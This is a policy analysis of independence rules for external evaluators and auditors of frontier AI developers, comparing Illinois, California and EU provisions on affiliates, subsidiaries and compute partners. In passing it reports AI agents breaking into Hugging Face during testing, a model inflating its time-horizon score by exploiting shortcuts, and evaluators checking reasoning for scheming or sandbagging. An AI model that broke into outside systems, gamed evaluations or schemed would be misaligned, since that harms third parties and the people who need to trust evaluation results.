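# Independence rules for evaluators of frontier AI developers: corporate groups, subsidiaries and compute partners

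## What an external evaluator does and what independence requires

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make claims about the safety of their models, for instance that a model gives no serious help to someone planning a biological weapon, or that it would be hard to steal. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices, so that users, insurers, investors and governments need not take such claims on trust. Evaluators include non-profit organisations, commercial firms and government institutes. Much of their work depends on voluntary agreements with developers, though Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028.

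An independence rule disqualifies an evaluator, or requires safeguards, because of its ties to the company it checks. The reasoning is old and comes from other industries. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), published by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that companies may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would, and treats independence as the foundation of auditing in other fields. An outsider who profits when the developer does well has the same conflict of interest. Such a rule is hard to draft because "the company" is seldom a single entity. A large developer may have a parent, foreign subsidiaries, investors and suppliers of computing power, and an evaluator with no ties to the developer itself may have many ties to them.

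### Testing, auditing and reviewing incidents

The most familiar task is testing a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside organisations early versions of GPT-5 to run their own tests on, in some cases without the usual safety mitigations. Several also received the model's written reasoning, which they could check for scheming or deliberate underperformance. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI also asked external experts to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with it. It asked for a review because few organisations outside the large laboratories could have repeated the experiment, and it changed the method after the experts' comments.

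The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts external evaluation by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests, examine the same safety claim by different methods, or supplement the developer's team by designing tests for its internal use. The Forum calls all three third-party assessment, although an outsider who supplements the developer's team works much as a consultant does.

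Auditing compliance with a safety framework is a wider job. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for, at what threshold it will act and which protections it will then apply. An auditor checks whether the developer does what it promised. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors should verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have access to non-public information, such as governance records, training processes, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They want the audit to cover the whole organisation because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

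The non-profit METR has already done something close to such an audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that, for risks from misaligned AI, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at release.

Evaluators also review incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises to form their own understanding of how the agents had behaved. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation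 covered, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would address those causes.

### Model evaluations and audits

The term "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one test or measurement within an assessment, and an assessment as the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more loosely, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation operating it. The phrase "model evaluation" avoids the ambiguity. The most common kind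 is the capability evaluation, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines as a test of how well a model performs certain tasks. An audit examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to give others assurance about them. For example, a model evaluation can show that a model writes working attack code, while an audit would examine whether the developer ran that test before release, as its framework promised, and who decided to proceed despite the result.

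Bias can enter a model evaluation as well as an audit, even though an evaluation is a measurement. OpenAI describes an evaluation of GPT-5.4 in which METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete, at a given rate of success, tasks that take a person roughly that long. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded them. OpenAI presents the correction as good practice, and it probably was. But the reader has to rely on whoever decided which successes to exclude, and the lower figure is convenient for a developer claiming that its model falls below some danger threshold. The limit on how much text a model may process also affects the result. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, raised that limit from 10 million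 to 100 million tokens (units of text) in a simulated cyberattack, performance rose by up to 59%, so an evaluator could make a model look safer by stopping a test early.

Independence therefore matters for both kinds of work, but the rules can differ. For example, IESBA (2024), which writes the international ethics code for accountants, puts independence standards for audits and reviews in one part of the code and those for other assurance work in another.

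### Threats to independence

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that US securities rules define the financial, employment and business relationships that impair a financial auditor's independence. Accountants also recognize other threats to independence, including self-review.

The most obvious threat to independence is a financial interest. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may lose money by publishing an unfavorable finding. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies they might audit, and that barring all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees often cannot sell their shares quickly because many developers are still private. An evaluator may also hold an interest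 indirectly, through an index fund or shares in another company that has invested in the developer.

Fees can also make an evaluator dependent on a developer, though more gradually and less visibly. OpenAI offers its assessors payment or free credits and says that no payment depends on the results. This removes only the most direct incentive to report favourable findings because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access to the models, depends on them. In other fields, a client typically becomes a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist evaluator may find it hard to keep each client below either threshold because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

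Self-review can compromise an evaluator's independence even without a financial interest in the developer or sympathy for it. A biosecurity firm would be reviewing its own work if it designed a developer's internal test for weapons-related knowledge, which the Frontier Model Forum would call supplementation, and a year later audited whether the developer's testing was adequate. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a set of notes for accountancy students, defines self-review to include judgements and services by anyone else in the same firm, so sending a different colleague would not solve the problem.

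According to *Ethical threats UK*, a text on the ethics of assurance firms, a close business relationship involves a common commercial interest. An evaluator would have such an interest if it built its testing product on a developer's model and sold the two together. It would benefit from the model's good reputation even if the developer never paid it a fee.

The last threat is past or future employment. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for audits. A drafter would have to decide how many years must pass before someone with that history could lead an audit of OpenAI. The same question arises for an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the developer next year, so Brundage and colleagues recommend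 cooling-off periods in both directions. Where a long period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees of developers work as subcontractors with a narrow technical role.

Rules about ties between organisations will not catch every conflict of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also includes political and ideological conflicts, which it considers harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An evaluator with no financial stake may still want a developer to fail or to beat a rival.

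### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties do not influence its judgement. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about those ties would have no reason to doubt its judgement. An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. One that owns shares in a developer may still report honestly, while the hope of a job there may influence one with no recorded ties.

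The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it is to settle the first question from outside. METR disclosed that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that while drafting it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected judgement calls about wording and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and the candour of the disclosure counts in its favour. OpenAI could also redact non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised only OpenAI's terms of access, not the investigators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes full editorial control for the evaluator among the minimum conditions of independence, alongside disclosure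 of conflicts and the absence of significant commercial ties. OpenAI's terms did not give the investigators full editorial control, whatever their state of mind.

Nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind, and outsiders often cannot inspect its contract either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines twelve evaluation projects, relies on observable indicators of independence because the contract terms are not public. An independence rule must likewise list ties that someone can check, so it must also identify its covered entities, the companies to which ties count.

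### One evaluator, several companies

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to audit a US developer. It owns no shares in the developer, employs none of its former staff and has never sold it anything. But it sells software to the developer's Irish subsidiary for €600,000 a year, out of annual revenue of €4 million, and runs its tests on free computing from the developer's cloud provider. Is the evaluator independent of the developer?

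A legal entity is an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The US developer and the Irish company are two legal entities even if they share a brand, an office system and a chief executive. The software contract binds only the Irish company, so if the rule refers only to "the developer", then read literally it gives the evaluator no tie to declare.

Control is the power to direct what a company does. It usually comes from holding more than half of the votes, but a contract or the right to appoint most of the directors can also confer it. A company that controls another is its parent, and the controlled company is a subsidiary. A parent and all its subsidiaries form a corporate group. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Two subsidiaries of one parent are therefore affiliates, even if neither owns shares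 in the other. Some rules define "affiliate" more broadly, so a drafter should always define the term.

The cloud company is outside the group. If it holds 25% of the votes in the developer, it cannot dictate decisions, but it has significant influence, which is the power to affect a company's decisions without controlling it. Accountants often presume significant influence when a shareholder holds 20% or more of the votes. The cloud company is still not an affiliate under the ordinary definition. Even if the cloud company held no shares, the developer might be unable to train its next model without it, and none of these concepts would cover that dependence.

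A holding, contract or company is material to an organisation if it is large enough, relative to that organisation, to matter to it. The same amount can therefore be material to one organisation and not to another. For a developer with revenue in the billions, €600,000 is negligible, but it is 15% of the evaluator's annual revenue, the higher of the two benchmarks from other fields. If the rule counts only income from the developer itself, none of the €600,000 counts.

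| Companies the rule covers | Software contract in Ireland | Free computing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Does not count | Does not count |
| The corporate group, within the United States only | Does not count | Does not count |
| The corporate group, worldwide | Counts | Does not count |
| The worldwide group and its compute suppliers | Counts | Counts |

The facts are the same in every row, but an evaluator that could honestly declare itself independent under the first rule would have two ties to disclose under the last. Whether either tie should disqualify the evaluator would depend partly on the size of the contract and the value of the computing, but that question doesn't arise under a rule that leaves the company out.

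So far the case has varied only the developer's side, but independence also depends on the evaluator's owners, funders and staff. If the cloud company owned the evaluator outright, the lack of a contract between the evaluator and the developer would make little difference. Brundage and colleagues say that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the developer, and that the audit firm should not depend on one client for a material part of its revenue. *Ethical threats UK* also covers immediate family members.

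Widening an independence rule on the developer's side does not widen it on the evaluator's side, or vice versa. A rule might cover every company in the developer's group but count only ties that the evaluating firm holds in its own name, in which case the firm's lead auditor could keep shares in the developer's parent company. Widening both sides also multiplies the number of possible ties to check. With 40 companies on one side and 30 people and organisations on the other, there are 1,200 possible pairs. It is also not always obvious who belongs on the evaluator's side. Of the three researchers METR sent to OpenAI, two were METR staff and the third worked for Redwood Research and joined under contract. A rule limited to the evaluator's employees would have missed him and any ties Redwood had.

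## What current AI laws and codes say about a developer's affiliates

Since July 2025, Illinois, California and the European Union have each adopted rules about who may check an AI developer. All require some form of independence, but they differ on which companies the evaluator must be independent of. An evaluator with a €600,000 contract in Ireland and free computing would have to work out separately whether it counts as independent in each place, and careful lawyers could disagree about the answer in Illinois.

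### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a "large frontier developer" to undergo outside audits from 2028. A frontier developer is a person who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if, "together with its affiliates", it had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act gives "affiliate" its ordinary meaning and includes control through intermediaries.

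Affiliates' revenue therefore helps determine which developers need an audit. A laboratory that earns $80 million a year must have one if its parent earns $10 billion. Without this rule, a rich group could avoid the audit by training its models in a small subsidiary.

Affiliates don't appear in the independence rule in Section 10(d). That section requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section, which covers matters such as its safety framework and transparency reports. The developer may not hire an auditor if either party "has a financial interest in the other party". This applies in both directions, so a developer that owns shares in an audit firm can't hire that firm. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

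On a narrow reading, only ties between the auditor and the developer itself count. The textual argument for this reading is strong. The Illinois General Assembly defined "affiliate" but used the word only in the revenue test, and in section 18, on ownership disclosures, it referred to a developer's "ultimate parent". Legislators evidently knew how to mention other companies in the group when they wanted to, and courts commonly presume that different wording within one statute is deliberate. The definition of "large frontier developer" also supports the narrow reading, because it describes a single company and counts its affiliates' revenue towards a threshold without making those affiliates developers.

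The wider reading relies on the word "person", which the Act defines to include individuals, companies, various other bodies and any "group of persons acting in concert". Since a frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model, several companies that train a model together might count as a single developer. Suppose one subsidiary employs the researchers, another owns the data centres, and the parent sets the budget and decides when training begins. Calling only the researchers' employer the developer would be artificial. If all three companies are the developer, an auditor with shares in any of them holds a prohibited interest.

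This argument is reasonable for a group organised in that way, but it can't make section 10(d) a group-wide rule. Companies act in concert by doing something together, and a sister company that sells advertising takes no part in training a model. If common ownership were enough to make a group one person, the words "together with its affiliates" would be redundant, since the group's revenue would already be the developer's. The definition of "affiliate" also presupposes that a company and its controller are separate persons. The wider reading may cover too much, because a cloud company outside the group that helps run the training might also be acting in concert with the developer. There are good arguments for covering such a company, but it is hard to believe that the legislature meant to do so through its definition of "person".

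Section 10(d) may cover shares in the parent for another reason. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and section 10(d) doesn't require the interest to be direct. Someone who owns shares in the parent gains when the developer gains, and so arguably has an indirect financial interest in the developer. This argument doesn't depend on a special meaning of "person", but it covers only companies above the developer. An auditor that owns part of the developer's Irish subsidiary, or part of a sister company, doesn't own any of the developer as a result.

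Without a definition, it is also unclear what kind or size of tie counts as a financial interest. Accountants usually take the term to mean shares, loans or similar instruments, which would exclude a contract to sell software. In ordinary usage, it might include any arrangement from which the auditor earns money. A California bill seems to use the broader sense. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), a copy of the bill as it stood in March 2026, barred any financial interest "other than financial compensation for performing an audit", an exception that would be unnecessary if fees could never be a financial interest. Illinois also sets no minimum size. Taken literally, section 10(d) would disqualify an auditor that owns a single share in the developer but might allow one that earns 15% of its revenue from the Irish subsidiary.

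Under the narrow reading, the financial-interest bar would not stop an audit firm from auditing a developer owned by the same parent company, as long as neither held an interest in the other. Yet the Act calls for "an independent audit" by a third party, consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, and hardly anyone would call this audit independent. Unless the legislature intended to let groups audit themselves, "independent" must mean more than having no financial interest. A court would probably reject the arrangement on that ground, but the word gives little guidance in less extreme cases, such as the software contract in Ireland.

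The audit report must describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, including ties that don't disqualify anyone. The law doesn't limit these to conflicts involving the developer, so a lead auditor's shares in the parent or in a cloud supplier should appear. But the firm has to report only how it manages its own conflicts, so the contract with the Irish subsidiary could go unmentioned. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it may redact trade secrets and certain other information.

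From January 2027, large frontier developers must also tell the state's emergency management agency who owns them. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the filing must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The agency would therefore learn of the cloud company's 25% stake if the developer were private, but not necessarily if it were publicly traded. The ownership information does not affect who may perform the audit.

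For now, the narrow reading better fits what the Illinois General Assembly wrote, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it. The prohibition applies to the developer rather than the auditor, and failing to obtain an independent audit carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so the first authoritative interpretation may be some years away. Asking a prospective auditor about its ties to the whole group costs far less than repeating the audit. The legislature could settle most of the question by adding "or its affiliates" to section 10(d) and defining "financial interest".

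### California AB 1405

California has taken a different approach in two laws completed on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law on an AI system or model. The law therefore applies well beyond frontier developers, but it doesn't require any of them to have an audit. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the companion bill, that several bills had proposed requiring independent audits but California had enacted none of those requirements.

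A registered auditor must stay independent of "the auditee". It must refuse the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit is not by itself such a tie. The law doesn't define "auditee", which presumably means the organisation under audit. In a large group, that could be the parent, the developer or one subsidiary, depending on how the parties describe the engagement.

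This matters less for the general test, which depends on a tie's likely effect on the auditor, even if the tie is not to the auditee. A large holding in the developer's parent could impair an auditor's judgement as much as a holding in the developer, and so could dependence on the developer's main cloud supplier. The test can therefore cover parents, subsidiaries, investors and compute partners without naming any of them. However, it can be unclear which ties the test disqualifies. A reasonable observer would probably doubt an auditor that earned 15% of its revenue from the Irish subsidiary. The free computing is harder to judge, since its effect might depend on how easily the auditor could buy computing elsewhere. Two honest firms could reach different conclusions about the same tie, and the one that was wrong would not find out until someone complained.

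The specific prohibitions are easier to apply, but some depend on the undefined word. The self-review rule bars an auditor from assessing its own work, including anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". Because work for the auditee is only an example, the ban arguably also covers a monitoring tool that the auditor built for a sister company and the auditee later adopted.

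Under the rule on former employees, an audit firm may not assign someone whom the auditee employed during the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. Someone who left the auditee's payroll department last month could join the team, since that job had nothing to do with AI controls. The rule also doesn't literally exclude a safety researcher who left the parent's laboratory six months ago if she never worked for the subsidiary under audit, though the general test might.

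The bill was stricter about jobs in March 2026. The version that AGORA collected barred auditors from accepting a job with an auditee for 12 months after completing an audit, as an exception to California's restrictions on non-compete agreements. Its 12-month rule for a developer's former employees also applied whatever job they had held. The enacted text bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee only while they are participating in the audit. Brundage and colleagues had recommended cooling-off periods in both directions, but California kept only the one for people who leave a developer to become auditors.

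The March version banned any financial interest in the auditee, which would have raised the same question about affiliates as the Illinois Act. The amendments replaced this ban with the vaguer test that was enacted. The new test permits an interest too small to influence anyone, which the ban would have prohibited, but it can exclude an auditor whose only financial tie is to the auditee's parent company.

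Under the text published by CalMatters, an accountant or accounting firm licensed in California satisfies all of the independence standards above by complying with its own professional standards, which include the Code of Professional Conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accounting firm and a specialist AI evaluator with the same ties to a developer's group could therefore face different rules about those ties.

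This route does not ordinarily bring in a group-wide rule, because the AICPA's detailed provisions on affiliates concern clients whose financial statements the accountant audits, reviews or, in some cases, compiles. An accountant who examines a developer's safety controls must still be independent of the party responsible for those controls, but the affiliate provisions would not ordinarily apply unless the firm also worked on the developer's financial statements. A firm that did both jobs would have to consider more companies when judging its independence than one that did only the AI audit.

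California can fill these gaps without another statute. Its Government Operations Agency may adopt regulations and further professional standards on independence, and it has until 2029 to define "auditee" for corporate groups. It can also investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry after giving them a chance to respond, and refer cases to the Attorney General. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates under its own procedures.

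### California SB 813

The companion law does mention affiliates. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. One criterion is that the organisation has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates". It must also reach conclusions and make recommendations free from the assessed party's control. The law does not define "affiliates", so the agency will have to choose between the ordinary definition and a broader one.

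An earlier draft excluded organisations with any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party or its affiliates. The legislature removed "financial" from that list. Instead, a designated organisation must ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement, and it may accept payment at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This may have been a practical concession, because any organisation that charges for assessments depends on its clients to some degree, and a literal ban on financial dependence could have excluded all of them.

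With this change, the hypothetical evaluator's contract with the Irish subsidiary is a financial relationship with an affiliate, which the evaluator would have to manage but which would not automatically make it fail the criterion. If the subsidiary instead ran the evaluator's computer systems, the evaluator would depend operationally on an affiliate and would fail. The cloud company providing the free computing holds only 25% of the developer, so it is not an affiliate in the ordinary sense, although relying on its computing also looks like operational dependence. The evaluator would fail if the same computing came from a cloud business inside the developer's group.

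California's clearest wording on affiliates applies to a voluntary scheme, since nobody has to use a designated organisation. Even within that scheme, the agency only has to consider the affiliate criterion when it writes its own criteria. The affiliate wording was also added late. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill as amended in June 2026, the criteria for these organisations concerned their technical ability to assess risk. Independence appeared mainly in the grounds for suspending an auditor, which included conflicts of interest.

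### The EU Code of Practice

The wording of SB 813 closely resembles that of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) and was probably modeled on it. The Code offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's page on the Code, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

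A developer that signs the Code, called a Signatory, agrees to have its models tested by qualified "independent external evaluators" as well as by its own staff. Under the glossary's definition of "independent external", an evaluator may be a natural or legal person but must not depend on the Signatory or its "subsidiaries or associates" for finances, operations or management. The evaluator must also be free from the Signatory's control when reaching conclusions or making recommendations. Ways to secure this include contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

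The glossary doesn't define "subsidiaries" or "associates". In accounting, an associate is a company over which another has significant influence, and the pairing with "subsidiaries" suggests that the drafters meant this. Under that reading, the two words cover companies in which the Signatory holds a stake, but not its parent, sister companies or investors. In the hypothetical case, the developer is an associate of the cloud company that owns 25% of it, but the cloud company is not an associate of the developer. In everyday English, "associates" can also mean business partners, which might include the cloud company, so an evaluator could not safely assume that it is excluded.

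Which companies the definition covers also depends on which company signs. If the parent signs, every company it controls is a subsidiary of the Signatory, so the rule covers the whole group. The rule does not cover the parent or the sister companies if the research subsidiary signs instead. Two groups with identical structures could therefore face different independence rules if they choose different signatories.

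The gap is serious because an evaluator owned by the Signatory's parent could qualify as independent on a literal reading. Such an evaluator may have no dealings with the Signatory or its subsidiaries, and it answers to the parent rather than to the Signatory. The Code is better read less literally. Its recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and an evaluation by a sister company does little for that aim. But under the same recitals, defined terms have their glossary meaning, so adding parents and sister companies to the glossary would be safer than leaving the matter to interpretation.

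The European Commission also tests for dependence, whereas Illinois tests for financial interest, and neither test is stricter in every case. An evaluator that owns a few shares in a developer has a financial interest in it but hardly depends on it, so Illinois would disqualify the evaluator, while the Code would leave the shares to its conflict-of-interest policy. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from the developer's Irish subsidiary depends on that subsidiary and fails the Code's test, but it may have no "financial interest" in the developer under the Illinois Act.

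The glossary allows no dependence, but that can't be meant literally, because signatories must give their evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, including computing budgets and engineering support. Free credits of the kind METR used at OpenAI would fit that provision. The Code sets no threshold for income from a subsidiary, so the evaluator with the €600,000 contract would know that the contract counts but not whether 15% of revenue amounts to dependence.

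The exceptions to external evaluation also matter to a drafter who wants to copy the definition. A Signatory can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one with an acceptable level of risk. It can also skip it if it fails to appoint qualified independent evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Each company added to the independence rule makes it slightly easier for a developer to report that it found no qualified independent evaluator. A distant tie to a sister company could therefore lead to no outside evaluation at all, which would be worse than an evaluation with a disclosed conflict. The danger is greatest where few organisations have the expertise to test for a particular risk.

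The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that a developer's safety report, due before a model's release, should document external evaluations. That documentation gives the Commission a chance to ask about an evaluator's ties, including those the glossary leaves out.

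### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Other independence rules in EU legislation each draw the boundary differently. Article 31 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and any other "operator" with an economic interest in the system. Operators include manufacturers, importers, distributors and businesses that use the system. The rule therefore covers a parent or sister company that has one of these roles, but not a company that only invests in the provider or rents computing power to it. The Article also bars notified bodies from consultancy that might conflict with their independence.

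Articles 68 and 92 apply more directly to frontier AI. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Those experts must meet the conditions that Article 68 sets for the EU's scientific panel on AI, including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An expert with ties to a rival developer could therefore fail this condition, even with no ties to the company under evaluation. Neither Article mentions affiliates, but many large cloud companies provide AI systems of their own, so a tie to one of them would often count as a tie to a provider. A tie to a data-centre landlord or chip maker that provides no AI would not.

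The broadest wording is in the Digital Services Act, a law on online services, not AI, adopted in 2022. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly audits by an auditor that has no conflict of interest with the provider or "any legal person connected to that provider". This covers more than subsidiaries. It should include parents and sister companies, and it might include a major investor or an exclusive supplier, but the Act doesn't define "connected".

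Article 37 partly offsets that vagueness by listing specific ties. An auditor must not have supplied the provider or a connected company with non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit began, and must agree not to do so for 12 months after it ends. It may not audit the same provider for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The Irish contract would break the rule on services if the evaluator's software related to the matters under audit. If it were payroll software, only the general ban on conflicts of interest would be relevant. This combination of a general ban and specific restrictions is a better starting point for a frontier AI rule than the Illinois clause, provided that the new rule defines "connected".

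### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework for a law that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. As quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the framework defines independence as "not having a financial interest in the developer" and also requires the individuals who conduct the review to be free of major conflicts. The evaluator would publish its review of the developer's risk report and would generally be free to publish whatever it liked except confidential information.

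The freedom to publish is generous, and more than METR had at OpenAI. But the proposal has the same weakness as SB 315, because it counts a financial interest in the developer and doesn't mention the developer's parent, subsidiaries, investors or suppliers. The condition about individuals might cover a reviewer's shares in one of those companies, but not the evaluating organisation's contract with it. A short policy outline doesn't need to settle such details, but a legislature would have to if it copied the sentence into a statute.

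### The rules compared

In the table, "partners" are investors and compute suppliers outside the developer's corporate group.

| Rule | Who is checked | Which ties are barred | Do affiliates count? | Do partners count? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A financial interest in either direction; payment that depends on the result | Probably not, unless they train the model together; shares in a parent are arguable | Probably not | January 2028 |
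| California AB 1405, general route | Organisations whose AI controls are audited for compliance with state law | Ties likely to impair independence; self-review; some recent jobs; job talks during the audit | Not named, but the general test can cover them | Not named, but the general test can cover them | January 2029 |
| California AB 1405, accountants' route | The same organisations | Ties barred by professional standards, including the AICPA Code | Not ordinarily, for this kind of engagement | No specific rule | January 2029 |
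| California SB 813 | Parties that choose to use a designated organisation | Operational or management dependence; payment that depends on the result | Yes, but the term is undefined | Not named | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories that provide the most advanced models | Financial, operational or management dependence; control by the Signatory | Subsidiaries and associates, but not parents or sister companies | Only if they are associates of the Signatory | August 2025; enforcement of the AI Act's duties from August 2026 |
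| AI Act, Article 31 | Providers of certain high-risk AI systems | Ties to the provider, its competitors or interested operators; conflicting consultancy | Only if they are interested operators or competitors | Only if they are interested operators or competitors | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 68 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models that the Commission evaluates | Lack of independence from any AI provider | Only if they provide AI themselves | Only if they provide AI themselves | August 2026 for evaluations |
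| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The largest online platforms and search engines | Conflicts of interest; related services within 12 months; more than ten years as auditor; fees that depend on the result | Yes, as connected legal persons | Possibly | 2023 for the first platforms |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Developers of advanced models | A financial interest; major conflicts of individual reviewers | Not named | Not named | None; a proposal only |

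## Evidence that financial ties change what evaluators report

Illinois bars auditors that have a financial interest in a developer, and the EU Code of Practice bars evaluators that depend on a developer. Both rules are based on the assumption that these ties affect what evaluators report. The most useful tests of that assumption come from other fields, such as pollution audits and credit ratings, where researchers could compare an evaluator's report with a second measurement or with a rival evaluator's opinion of the same thing.

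### When the client chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

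Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half of these for a reformed audit that ran for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
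- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution at a typical plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

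The old system produced largely fictional reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this false reporting by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

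Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system than at the others. The same firm could be fairly honest or quite dishonest depending on who had hired it and who might check its work, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered, because every reformed plant received the whole package, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately. Money alone might explain some of the change, since plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly. Some auditors may have invented readings because they couldn't afford to take them, rather than to please anyone. Reported pollution rose by 0.257 standard deviations when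 the accuracy bonus began, but the bonus began at every reformed plant at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

The parts of the reform also depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks, and if auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could still take bribes. A rule that only disqualified auditors with certain ties would be a much smaller reform than Gujarat's and can't be expected to have the same effect.

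The Gujarat experiment still suggests a weakness in the Illinois approach. Section 10(d) prohibits a fee that depends on the result, but the developer chooses its auditor. A plant in Gujarat could get a lenient audit without writing leniency into the contract, because it could hire a different auditor the following year.

### When the evaluator and the client share an owner

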